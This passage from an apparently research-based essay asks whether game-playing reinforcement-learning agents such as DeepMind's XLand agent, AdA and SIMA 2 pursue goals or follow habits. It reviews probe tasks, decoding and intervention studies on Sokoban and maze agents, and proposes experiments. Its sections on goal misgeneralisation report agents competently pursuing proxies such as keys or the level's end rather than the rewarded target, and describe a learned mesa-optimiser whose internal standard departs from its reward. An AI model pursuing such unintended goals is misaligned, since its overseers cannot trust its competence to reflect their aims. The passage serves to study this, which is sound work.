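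The phrase can also mean using the result of one experiment to draw conclusions about others that nobody has run, as a scientist with a hypothesis does. Three Spheres Jumbled can't test for this ability, since learning that one sphere is wrong doesn't help identify which of the other two is right. The ordinary version of Wrong Pair Disappears can't test for it either, because AdA has too little information about the hidden rules to infer much from a dead end.

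An easier version of Wrong Pair Disappears could test for it. In that version, AdA's input shows that one unknown pair makes the black cube, that another unknown pair disappears without making anything, and that the two pairs share one object. Suppose the world contains six different objects (an invented number) and AdA has just lost two of them by combining the wrong pair. Of the 15 possible pairs, 14 remain untried, but only eight of those contain exactly one of the lost objects, as the right pair must. An agent that only avoids what failed, and otherwise chooses at random, would next try one of the six impossible pairs 43% of the time, while an agent that draws the inference would never try one.

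AdA would also favour the lost objects if it habitually returned to objects that reacted last time. But then it should favour them equally in the ordinary version, where it doesn't know that the pairs overlap. If AdA favoured them only in the easier version, that would be good evidence that it reasons from the rules. The team tested AdA on both versions but doesn't report which pairs AdA tried.

*The Tools Challenge* (Allen et al., 2019) made this kind of comparison for people, testing explanations of how they choose tools by trial and error across 20 levels of a game. Its proposed model, which simulates actions before trying them and updates its estimates of which tools and actions are best, fitted human performance significantly better than alternatives based on deep reinforcement learning. Fitting rival models to AdA's attempts in the same way would show whether its exploration needs an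 explanation beyond the simple rule. Until someone does this, the team's phrase only describes what AdA's behaviour looks like, and what produces it remains an open question.

### When the usual way of moving things destroys them

In three of the probes, AdA's normal way of moving objects can destroy them. In Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object that the agent lifts, so it has to push the cubes with its body. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The agent has to push them with a third object. In Transform to Transport, lifting and touching are again destructive, so the agent has to turn one of the objects into something it can carry safely, carry that to the right place and turn it back.

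These tasks distinguish between the explanations better than Three Spheres Jumbled does, because the agent has to change its method, not just choose a different object. The table also includes three probes where the main danger is acting with too little care.

| Probe | If a goal guides the choice of means | If exploratory habits drive the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Push, Don't Lift | After a loss, stops lifting and pushes the cubes where they are needed | Keeps lifting, or bumps the cubes into place by accident |
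| Spacer Tool | Pushes with an object that would otherwise be irrelevant | Keeps handling the two fragile objects, or ignores them |
| Transform to Transport | Gives up a needed object for a while, once it knows how to get it back | Avoids the change, or makes it without going on to the next step |
| Irreversible Production, rules visible | Avoids the useless rules from the first trial | Triggers whichever rule is easiest to trigger |
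| Don't Act | Leaves both objects alone from the start | Touches them while moving around |
| Don't Peek | Stops looking around once it has seen the harm | Looks around as usual |

AdA failed at Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport. The team plots its rewards on the other four probes but doesn't discuss its behaviour there, and rewards alone don't show how it earned them. In Push, Don't Lift, for instance, AdA might knock the cubes into the right place while walking about, then repeat what had worked. Its score would climb over the trials just as it would if AdA had understood that lifting was the problem. Its behaviour after losing the first cube would be more informative. An agent that has drawn a conclusion about lifting should hesitate to lift the second cube, while one that avoids only the exact action that failed would go on to lift it.

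The failure at Spacer Tool could reflect AdA's habits or a lack of precise control. AdA rarely if ever had to use one object to move another in training, and it didn't invent the method when it needed to. But an agent that the team had fine-tuned on the probes failed as well. Fine-tuning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so it can't help if the agent never succeeds even by accident. Using another object to push a fragile one, without the agent touching the fragile one itself, may require more precise control than AdA has. In that case AdA would fail even with a clear goal and the right idea. A researcher could test this by counting how often AdA carries the third object towards the fragile ones, whether or not the push then works.

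To make progress in Transform to Transport, the agent has to get rid of an object that its goal requires. Training discouraged this, because in most training tasks a needed object that vanished into a dead end was a serious loss. An agent that plans could accept the loss if it knew how to reverse it. But the rules are hidden, so AdA would first have to discover both changes, probably by accident. It may have failed because it never found them, so its failure is weaker evidence against a goal than it would be if AdA had known the rules.

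In one multiplayer probe, Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates two players, who have to pass three objects over it in a particular order. A separate AdA, trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks, played as both players and improved with more trials. These agents made use of a partner, unlike the 2021 agents, which never discovered that another player was following them. In half of their training tasks, they had partners who shared their goal, so passing objects to a partner may have been familiar.

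On 216 cooperative test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of this AdA did much better together than one copy did with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work. The gap probably overstates the benefit of cooperation, because a random partner can also get in the way or use up an object the other player needs.

### When exploring does harm

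Irreversible Production is similar to Wrong Pair Disappears but harder, with several dead ends that make the task unsolvable for the rest of the trial. When the rules are hidden, a first mistake there is weak evidence about AdA's goals.

When all rules are visible, AdA's input contains everything needed to work backwards from the goal object to the objects already in the world. An agent that did this would avoid the dead ends from the start, while one that habitually triggered any rule whose ingredients were within reach would run into them. That habit might be enough for Small Workstation, where the description mentions no dead-end rules, so AdA's success there with all rules visible is weaker evidence of planning than the length of the task suggests.

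In Don't Act and Don't Peek, exploring can't help at all. The goal is already met when the trial begins, so AdA earns a reward of 1 at every timestep, and no other arrangement could earn more. In Don't Act, lifting or touching either of the two objects destroys it and ends the reward. In Don't Peek, looking at an object destroys it, so the best policy is to look only at the sky.

In Don't Act, an agent that understood its situation would leave the objects alone even before it knew about the rule, because it could only lose by touching them. If AdA touched them anyway, this would be evidence that it handles objects out of a habit its goal doesn't control. The evidence would be stronger if AdA touched them again after losing the reward in an earlier trial. Success would be less informative, because an agent with a habit of standing still while reward is coming in would also pass.

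Don't Peek is harder to interpret. AdA starts facing a random direction and may destroy an object before it has done anything. It also normally learns where things are by looking around, which is harmless in nearly all other tasks. The later trials are therefore the better test, because to succeed in them AdA would have to stop looking around, which is part of almost everything else it does.

### Showing AdA what to do

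The team also tested whether AdA could learn from demonstrations, which it had never seen in training. In the first trial, an agent fine-tuned on the probes controlled AdA's body while AdA received its usual inputs. AdA controlled its own body from the second trial onward.

On the median probe, AdA scored higher after a demonstration than without one, whatever the number of trials. It didn't fully match the demonstrator in the second trial. Demonstrations harmed its performance on only one of the 30 probes, but how much they helped depended on the task.

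AdA easily learned short routes and solutions with one or two rules from a demonstration. In the Same Signature task, which requires two objects of the same colour, it normally tried different objects until it found the rule. After a demonstration, it triggered the right rule immediately and earned a perfect score. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. Irreversible Production was an exception. It also needs three rules, but the objects for the last one lie close together, and AdA behaved optimally after the demonstration.

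AdA's difficulties with Small Workstation are more revealing. The demonstrator moved the objects cleanly, but AdA knocked some out of place, creating situations the demonstration hadn't included. It then scored about the same as it did without the demonstration. If AdA had learned what each step was for, it could have put the displaced objects back or worked around them. It seems instead to have relied on remembering which step came next, although poor memory for a long sequence might also explain the scores.

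The Antimatter probe gave a similar result. The goal is to keep every black sphere out of the line of sight of every yellow one. The agent can hide the spheres from each other, or make a black and a yellow one touch, which destroys both. After a demonstration, AdA triggered the rule that destroys the spheres, but the team didn't see it immediately hide the remaining ones from each other.

People gave demonstrations for six of the probes. AdA still did not solve Spacer Tool or Transform to Transport after a successful human demonstration, so it failed at Spacer Tool even when it didn't have to invent the method. The team suggests that these tasks may be too different from AdA's training tasks. This again points to limits on what AdA can do or remember, and makes the failure harder to use as evidence about its goals.

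The human demonstrations helped most in a task where AdA's own exploration had gone wrong. A yellow cube is visible from the starting point but drops out of sight before the path divides, and the cube is on the right. According to the team's website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA tends to keep exploring the left path for several trials without earning any reward. An agent that followed the simple rule of changing what had failed would lose at most one trial here, so AdA did worse than that rule, which matches a planner in Three Spheres Jumbled.

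After one demonstration, AdA reliably went right in the second trial and earned more reward than the person had. It could evidently walk to the cube, and its memory of a rewarded route was enough to overcome its preference for the left path. Its own unrewarded trials did not overcome that preference, at least at first, so AdA seems to have learned more readily from success than from failure in this task.

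With only a few trials, AdA does better in a matching probe where the world is the same but the goal is a black cube on the left. The team suspects that training gave AdA a preference for black cubes or for things on its left. AdA may also have lost track of the yellow cube once it was out of sight, and then followed that preference. Either way, the goal had too little influence on which path AdA took.

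## Changing the goal and looking inside the network

In both the explicit-goal and the exploratory-heuristic explanations, the goal determines where the 2021 agent heads. The explanations differ on whether the goal also determines what the agent does with everything else in the room. We can't separate the two influences using the filmed runs, because the goal never changes in them. Stooke and colleagues ran one experiment in which the goal changed, and they also searched the network's activity for information about the goal. Researchers working with smaller agents altered those agents' network activity to see what they would do.

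### A new goal after one minute

Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks from the test set, each with a goal consisting of a single relation. They extended each run from two minutes to three, gave the agent one goal for the first minute, and replaced it with a different one for the remaining two. They counted only the score from the last two minutes, and the co-players stood still throughout. For comparison, the same agent played the same games, but the researchers wiped its memory when the goal changed, as if a new run were starting. The scores were almost identical, although the agent had never encountered a change of goal within a run during training.

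The agent evidently acts on whatever goal it is currently receiving, since an agent that had settled into a routine for its first goal would have lost reward after the change. The network's design largely explains this. Its memory takes in images and signals from the agent's body but not the goal. The goal enters at a later stage, and the network reads it again at every timestep. After the change, the old goal remained only in traces of what the agent had been looking at, doing and holding.

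The same design limits what an intention could be in this agent. A person who decides to build a ramp can remember the decision and return to it later. But as Stooke and colleagues describe the network, what it works out from the goal affects its memory only through the actions that result. At each timestep, the agent therefore has to work out again, from the goal and the remembered scene, that the slab it is carrying belongs against the ledge. Holding the slab in front of the ledge may be enough to prompt that inference.

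The near-tie also suggests that the agent gained almost nothing on average from keeping its memory, even though it had already spent a minute in the room and might have known where to find the next object. Perhaps a fresh look around was enough for such simple goals, or perhaps its memories helped in some tasks and misled it in others.

The experiment settles little about blocked routes, because the agent could walk to nearly everything it needed and habits alone could have taken it to a new destination. Stooke and colleagues report only scores, so it's unclear what the agent did with objects that weren't part of either goal. A more informative version would use the world without a ramp, switch the goal to a target on the lower floor just after the agent picked up a slab, and record whether the agent put the slab down.

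### The goal-attention module

A goal in XLand can list several acceptable outcomes, or options. The network has a component for dealing with them, the goal-attention module, whose design follows from a simple fact about values. Let V*(g) be the most discounted reward that any policy could expect from goal g in a given world. If g consists of options g₁ to gₙ joined by "or", then

V*(g) ≥ max[ V*(g₁), …, V*(gₙ) ],

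because an agent with several acceptable outcomes can always concentrate on the best one. The whole goal may be worth more than any single option, since the agent can start on one and move to another if circumstances change.

Before the module runs, a separate part of the network predicts which relations in the goal are currently true. The module then uses the goal to select what matters from the memory's output and summarise the situation, once for the whole goal and once for each option. From each summary, it estimates how much reward the agent would collect by pursuing that goal or option until the end of the run. The module normally acts on the summary for the whole goal, but switches to an option's summary if that option has a higher estimate. During training, Stooke and colleagues also penalised the network for the squared difference between the whole goal's estimate and the estimate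 it used, which pulls the whole goal's estimate towards the one used.

Suppose an agent's value estimates are 30 for the whole goal and 12, 5 and 28 for its three options, on a scale where earning reward at every timestep of a full run would give a value of about 99. The module uses the summary for the whole goal. The agent then turns a corner, and the estimate for the first option jumps to 60, as expected if reward were about seven seconds away and then lasted. The module switches to the summary for that option, and the agent's next actions depend on it.

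Stooke and colleagues describe a similar run. One option in the goal was to put the black pyramid on the orange floor, and another was to put it near a yellow sphere. The agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the sphere was behind it. At first the estimate for the whole goal was closest to the estimate for the orange-floor option, and the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. After about two and a half seconds, it saw the sphere. The estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, the estimate for the whole goal followed, and the agent put the pyramid next to the sphere instead.

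Stooke and colleagues write that this hints at intentional decisions. But they built the separate estimates, the comparison and the switch into the network, so finding them there after training is not a discovery. The network did have to learn the content of the estimates, and it learned that a yellow sphere in view makes one option more promising.

This was also a choice between outcomes listed in the goal, both of which required the black pyramid. Getting around a blocked route requires a choice between means that aren't in the goal. In the world without a ramp, the goal had only one option, which didn't involve a slab, so the module had no alternatives to compare. The module may still have helped the agent pick out relevant parts of the scene, but option switching can't explain why the agent used a slab.

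Even in the run with the yellow sphere, the timing is the only published evidence that the estimates caused the agent to turn. A researcher could test this by keeping the estimate for the sphere option artificially low after the sphere comes into view. If the agent still took the pyramid to the sphere, something other than the comparison of estimates would have to be the cause.

### Decoding the network's activity

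To find out what else the network represents, Stooke and colleagues recorded its activity over 30,000 runs on test tasks and built self-organising maps (Kohonen networks) of it. Such a map is a sheet of points, here arranged in a disc, and each point stands for one pattern of activity. The procedure takes a recorded moment, finds the point whose pattern is most similar, and shifts that pattern slightly towards the recording. It also shifts the patterns of neighbouring points, with smaller shifts for points further away. After many repetitions, similar states of the network lie close together on the disc. Stooke and colleagues made separate maps for the memory, the part that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module.

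The procedure uses no labels, so it can't be led towards a property that the researchers hope to find. Only afterwards did they check, for each point, how often a given property was true at the moments assigned to it, and use this share to guess whether the property held. They measured the guesses by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases identified + share of false cases identified).

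If an agent earned reward a tenth of the time, always guessing "no reward" would be right 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Stooke and colleagues counted a property as represented if it could be predicted with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%.

By this criterion, the network represents whether the agent is in a rewarding state, even though it never receives the reward as an input. Another property, being in a rewarding state while the network correctly predicts the relevant relations, also met the criterion. The finding supports the suggestion from the run with the three cubes that the agent recognises success by looking.

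However, training had pushed the network towards this result. The simulator supplied correct answers to train the part that predicts which relations are true, and reward trained the value estimates. A network trained on both should learn to distinguish rewarding from unrewarding states, whether or not it uses that distinction to choose how to pursue its goal.

The maps also suggest how information moves through the network. Whether the agent was holding something and whether the run had just started showed up in the memory and after the goal-attention module, but not in the goal encoding. The number of options in the goal showed up in the goal encoding but not after the module. The goal encoding also clearly separated cases in which one relation still had to change from cases in which several did, but after the module the two lay in similar regions of the map. Stooke and colleagues suggest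 that this distinction becomes less relevant closer to the choice of action, although one might expect it to matter right up to that choice when an agent is planning around a blocked route.

None of the maps showed the state of every relation in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent has a good but focused understanding of the world. If so, an agent whose chosen option becomes impossible may have little information available about the other options. But a flat map keeps only the broadest patterns in the network's activity, so a classifier trained to find this information might have succeeded. The test was also strict, because it covered every relation in the goal at once.

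In the world without a ramp, the map of the goal-attention module ten seconds into the run looked very similar to the map at the end of the yellow sphere run. Stooke and colleagues call this pattern a "content" state. The similarity indicates that the network registers success in much the same way in different tasks, but it isn't evidence about the disputed seconds, when the agent was throwing objects and freezing the slab.

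They also checked whether the value estimates were consistent, meaning that the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for each option. For goals with two or three options, the estimates were consistent about 90% of the time. The training penalty encourages consistency without guaranteeing it, so this figure measures how well the penalty worked. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, since a network that always gave the whole goal a far too high value would be perfectly consistent.

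All these results come from decoding, which is reading information from a network's activity. The network could contain this information without using it. A causal intervention would test this by changing the activity and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, but Stooke and colleagues don't report one.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, intervened on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its actions. It learned from 250 million moves.

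The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the numbers at one square whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution itself. The probes did far better than ones that received the board instead of the network's activity.

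The predictions for the whole board together form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow over the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, the decoded routes became steadily more accurate. Such pauses let the agent solve extra puzzles, but only once it had trained long enough for the probes to read its routes well.

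For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They left the board unchanged and altered how the network represented certain squares. To the squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probes associate with "never", and to one square at the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a direction. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

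| Layer changed | Agent's own path: learned pattern | Agent's own path: random pattern | Box's path: learned pattern | Box's path: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns, which were of similar size, varied greatly in their effect, and some sent the agent the long way by luck. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. When the researchers supplied only the beginning of the long route, the network filled in the rest. This is close to blocking a route inside the network, and the agent responded by completing another route to the same outcome.

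Bush and colleagues also tested real obstacles. In some hand-made levels, after the agent's first step, they added a wall across the route it was planning for a box. Over the next few steps, the decoded plan changed to a way around the wall. When they instead removed a wall to open a better route, the agent switched to it in only some levels. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. They present these tests as a handful of illustrated examples and give no success rates.

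The agent also formed plans when the researchers removed it from the board. Its plans still connected boxes to targets, although on some of these boards the plan later disappeared. With the agent removed, it had no position on the board that could have triggered a habit.

### How the Sokoban network revises a plan

In a more detailed follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design trained on ten-by-ten boards. They found that they could read the plan without probes, because individual channels (one number per square across the board) already hold it. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels.

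To test this classification, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could recompute from the latest view of the board. Erasing the path channels' stored information cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

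Over 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing the channels. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the channels that hold the agent's path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that probes also pick up channels that only vary along with the plan, which is the usual danger with decoding. The 53.2% figure is lower than the one for boxes partly because the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box.

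Connections between channels extend a plan one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same connections carry back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and leaves room for an alternative. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of connection in four other networks trained from different starting points.

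Each of these parts is a simple local rule, such as "continue in the same direction" or "weaken a route that hits a wall", and none looks much like a goal. But together they choose a route based on where the target is, and replace that route when an obstacle makes it useless. This is selecting and revising means in the sense that the explicit-goal explanation requires. Finding simple routines in XLand's network would therefore not show that the agent lacked a goal. To find that out, one would have to check whether the routines together responded to what the outcome required.

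Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned in training to pursue goals by internal reasoning. They add that its internal standard differs from the reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 of a point for each move, but the strength of a planned route doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect box and target sooner. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes.

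The Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce such a mechanism without anyone designing it, but not that it did so in XLand. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, always has the same kind of goal, meets walls across promising routes in ordinary training, and never has to use an object in a new way. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of plans in a second game and in a different kind of network, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Arghal and colleagues report using related methods to recover multi-step plans from a language-model agent.

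### Competent agents that pursued the wrong target

Earlier experiments had shown why it is risky to infer a goal from competent behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that kept their skills in a new situation but used them to pursue something other than what the designers had rewarded.

One agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent learned to find the coin anywhere after training with the coin's position varied over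 the last 20% of the level.

Another agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour influenced its choice more than shape. A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

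The agent with the keys is the most relevant example for the question of slabs. Keys had nearly always been worth having in training, and the agent came to pursue them for their own sake. An XLand agent could have come to value moving objects in the same way. Its training was far more varied, because the outcomes it had to bring about changed from task to task. That should help, but only where the variety separates the goal from what usually goes with it. If moving things was nearly always useful or harmless in XLand's training, even millions of tasks would not have taught the agent to move them only when doing so served its goal.

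Langosco and colleagues also looked at the CoinRun agent's value estimates. Over 950 images from different stages of the game, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was highest near the wall at the end of the level. They then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent kept going right and passed through. If the agent had been pursuing the place where its value estimate was highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

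In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimated value and the part that chose actions had learned different things. That is a reason for caution about the XLand recordings, where predicted reward serves as a guide to what the agent has understood. XLand's network connects the two parts more closely, since its estimates help determine which summary the agent acts on. Even so, the rise in predicted reward after the agent froze the slab doesn't establish that it froze the slab in order to reach the pyramid.

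Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from an incapable one. They take a recorded path τ and compare its probability under two mixtures. One mixture consists of policies that pursue some reward R, and the other of "devices", which are policies not optimised for anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if p_agent is larger while the true reward is low. In a small grid world, a path that led competently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed.

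The method would be hard to use in XLand. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which devices the mixture contains. The stronger version of the exploratory-heuristic explanation proposes a large set of habits that take the goal as an input. Such a set would look like an agent on most tasks, so the comparison would be fair only if the mixture included it as a device.

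A simpler cause of misdirected behaviour can be that the network doesn't represent the relevant feature at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the internal state of its CoinRun agent seemed not to represent the coin. The original experiment slightly conflicts with this, because the agent of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't detect it would have. If Trinh and colleagues are right about their agent, goal-directed planning could not have led it to the coin. Something similar may have happened at XLand's chasm, if the network never learned to represent whether a pit has a way out.

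### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is a detailed study of the internals of another agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, as if the sight of nearby cheese attracted the agent.

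About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To test these channels, the researchers replaced their activity with a recording from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the recording had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

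They could also redirect the agent by hand. At that stage the network has 32,768 activation values. Setting a single one of them to a high value often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The method worked better for some places than for others, and less well far from the path to the top-right corner. To measure it, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the n moves that lead directly to a square and took the nth root:

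(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In small mazes with no cheese present, the average probability per move was 0.647 when the researchers changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Over a path of 20 moves at those constant probabilities, changing all 11 would make the agent about four times as likely to go straight to the square. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

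This is the causal test that the XLand study lacks, and it succeeded at least partly. Mini and colleagues showed that the agent uses an internal marker of a place to decide where to go, but they didn't block its way and test whether the marker helped it find another way to get there. The agent's goals also depend on context, since it heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. This fits the mixed view better than the idea that a single goal fully controls the agent.

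### The equivalent experiment for the missing ramp

The Sokoban and maze studies suggest how to test the agent that climbed the slab. The test first needs a set of rooms that differ in one respect at a time. One room would have a pyramid on a ledge with no ramp, as in the original task. Another would add a ramp, and a third would have the pyramid on the lower floor. Each room should contain slabs, some unhelpful objects, and an unfamiliar second way up, such as a cube that the agent could use as a step where the ledge is lower. The agent should start within sight of the pyramid, so that its memory can hold the pyramid's height from the beginning.

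The researchers would then train probes to read from the network whether the target is on a higher floor than the agent, and whether the agent will carry a particular slab to the ledge within the next five seconds. They would label the second from what the agent goes on to do, as Bush and colleagues did. For comparison, another set of probes should receive only the image and the goal. Because the memory has no access to the goal, a plan for the slab is more likely to show up after the goal-attention module, while the height of the pyramid could already be in the memory.

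If the probes succeed, the researchers can change the network's activity. Stages after the memory start afresh at each timestep, so the researchers would have to repeat any change there throughout the run. Three changes would be particularly useful.

| Change to the activity | Explicit goal | Exploratory heuristics | Goal steering habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target marked as being on the lower floor | Leaves the slabs alone and walks towards the target | Handles objects as before once it is stuck | Leaves the slabs alone if height sets off the slab routine |
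| Target marked as being on the lower floor, just after a slab lands against the ledge | Doesn't freeze the slab | Freezes it as often as before | Doesn't freeze it if the routine depends on height |
| Every slab marked as "will not carry" | Tries the cube at the lower part of the ledge | Grabs whatever else is close | Falls back on throwing |

Changing the target's height would show whether the outcome controls what the agent does with objects that its goal doesn't name. It can't distinguish the explicit-goal explanation from the mixed view, because a routine for high targets would also respond to height. Marking the slabs as unavailable could distinguish them, because the agent would lose the familiar means and be left with one it has rarely or never used.

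A clumsy change could break the network, and the agent might then wander about and knock things over, which would look like exploration. The researchers should apply the same changes in the room with a ramp and check that the agent can still walk and carry objects normally. Random patterns of the same size would show how much any disturbance matters, as would recordings from other runs in which the target was at the same height. Mini and colleagues used this second method with the cheese.

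The researchers should record which object the agent picks up first, where it takes that object and how often it freezes a slab. A moderate number of runs would be enough. Suppose the agent normally takes a slab to the ledge first in 60% of runs, and the change reduces this to 30%. The difference would be about four and a half times its standard error with 100 runs in each condition, but only twice its standard error with 20.

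Researchers outside DeepMind would need a substitute for XLand. They could use a version of Sokoban with trenches, in which a box pushed into a trench makes a bridge. The training levels would always have another way across, just as XLand's training worlds always had ramps, but the test levels would not. Researchers could then watch the path channels to see whether a route for a box began growing towards the trench before the agent had pushed anything, and whether this stopped when they moved the target to the near side.

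## Agents built on language models in unfamiliar environments

The 2021 agent started training with no skills and no language, so any method it had for getting up a ledge came from XLand. A language model's training text includes descriptions of ramps, crates, ladders and people trapped in pits. If an agent built on a language model leans a plank against a ledge in a new game, it may be recalling a method from that text, which is far too large for anyone to check thoroughly. Its success in a new world is therefore weaker evidence of improvisation than the 2021 agent's success was in XLand.

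An agent that relies on recalled methods can still have a goal. Someone who remembers that crates make good steps, and fetches one to reach a high window, is choosing a means to an end. Recall suggests a goal if the agent recalls methods that suit the outcome rather than only those that the scene brings to mind. GPT-OSS-20B did the latter when it was drawn to the useless key.

Such an agent can also state its goal and its plan. This statement is itself an output of the network and may have little to do with what produces the actions, so decoding may still be necessary.

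### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that DeepMind built from Gemini, Google's family of language models, to play 3D video games. The agent sees the screen, operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, and takes instructions as words or sketches. It can write private reasoning or talk to the user as it plays.

To build SIMA 2, the team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check, keeping only those a person could finish within a time limit. As in XLand, removing hopeless tasks left the agent little opportunity to learn when to give up.

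Knowledge from text wasn't enough to play these games well. Without training on games, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to matching experienced players.

The team kept two other games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training. ASKA, a Viking survival game, came out in an early version in June 2024, so there was less text about it to learn from, although the training set included Valheim, another Viking survival game. The web has a great deal of text about Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks from two.

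People who had gaming experience, but not with these games, succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team say SIMA 2's initial results are approaching this level but warn against a direct comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agents failed through poor exploration. Poor exploration is the more relevant weakness here, because an agent has to explore to find another route when its usual one is blocked.

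SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game unlike its training games. It climbed ledges, jumped gaps and used an unfamiliar suction tool. But a person gave it instructions throughout, and the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen showed how the tool worked. In photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model, it could walk to places and objects users named. These demonstrations were reported without success rates, and the agent had little choice about how to carry out its instructions.

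The SIMA Team report no test that closes a familiar route or counts recoveries from failed attempts. Some training examples showed a player correcting errors, so SIMA 2 may have learned correction as a pattern of play. Other examples taught it to keep still after completing a task, so stopping on success is even weaker evidence of a goal than it was for the 2021 agent. SIMA 2 also has a short memory because it has to react quickly, so it might repeat a failed method only because the failure is no longer in its memory.

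SIMA 2 can improve by practising. One Gemini model sets tasks in ASKA, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on these attempts. On a fixed list of tasks, it at first scored above 50 on less than a quarter and eventually did so on all of them, with a higher average than people who had played for hours. This training changes the network's weights, unlike the recovery within an attempt that AdA showed. The scoring also rewards avoiding unnecessary actions, which XLand's reward never did. If a later version handles fewer irrelevant objects, the scoring may have directly trained that behaviour.

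### When the agent explains itself

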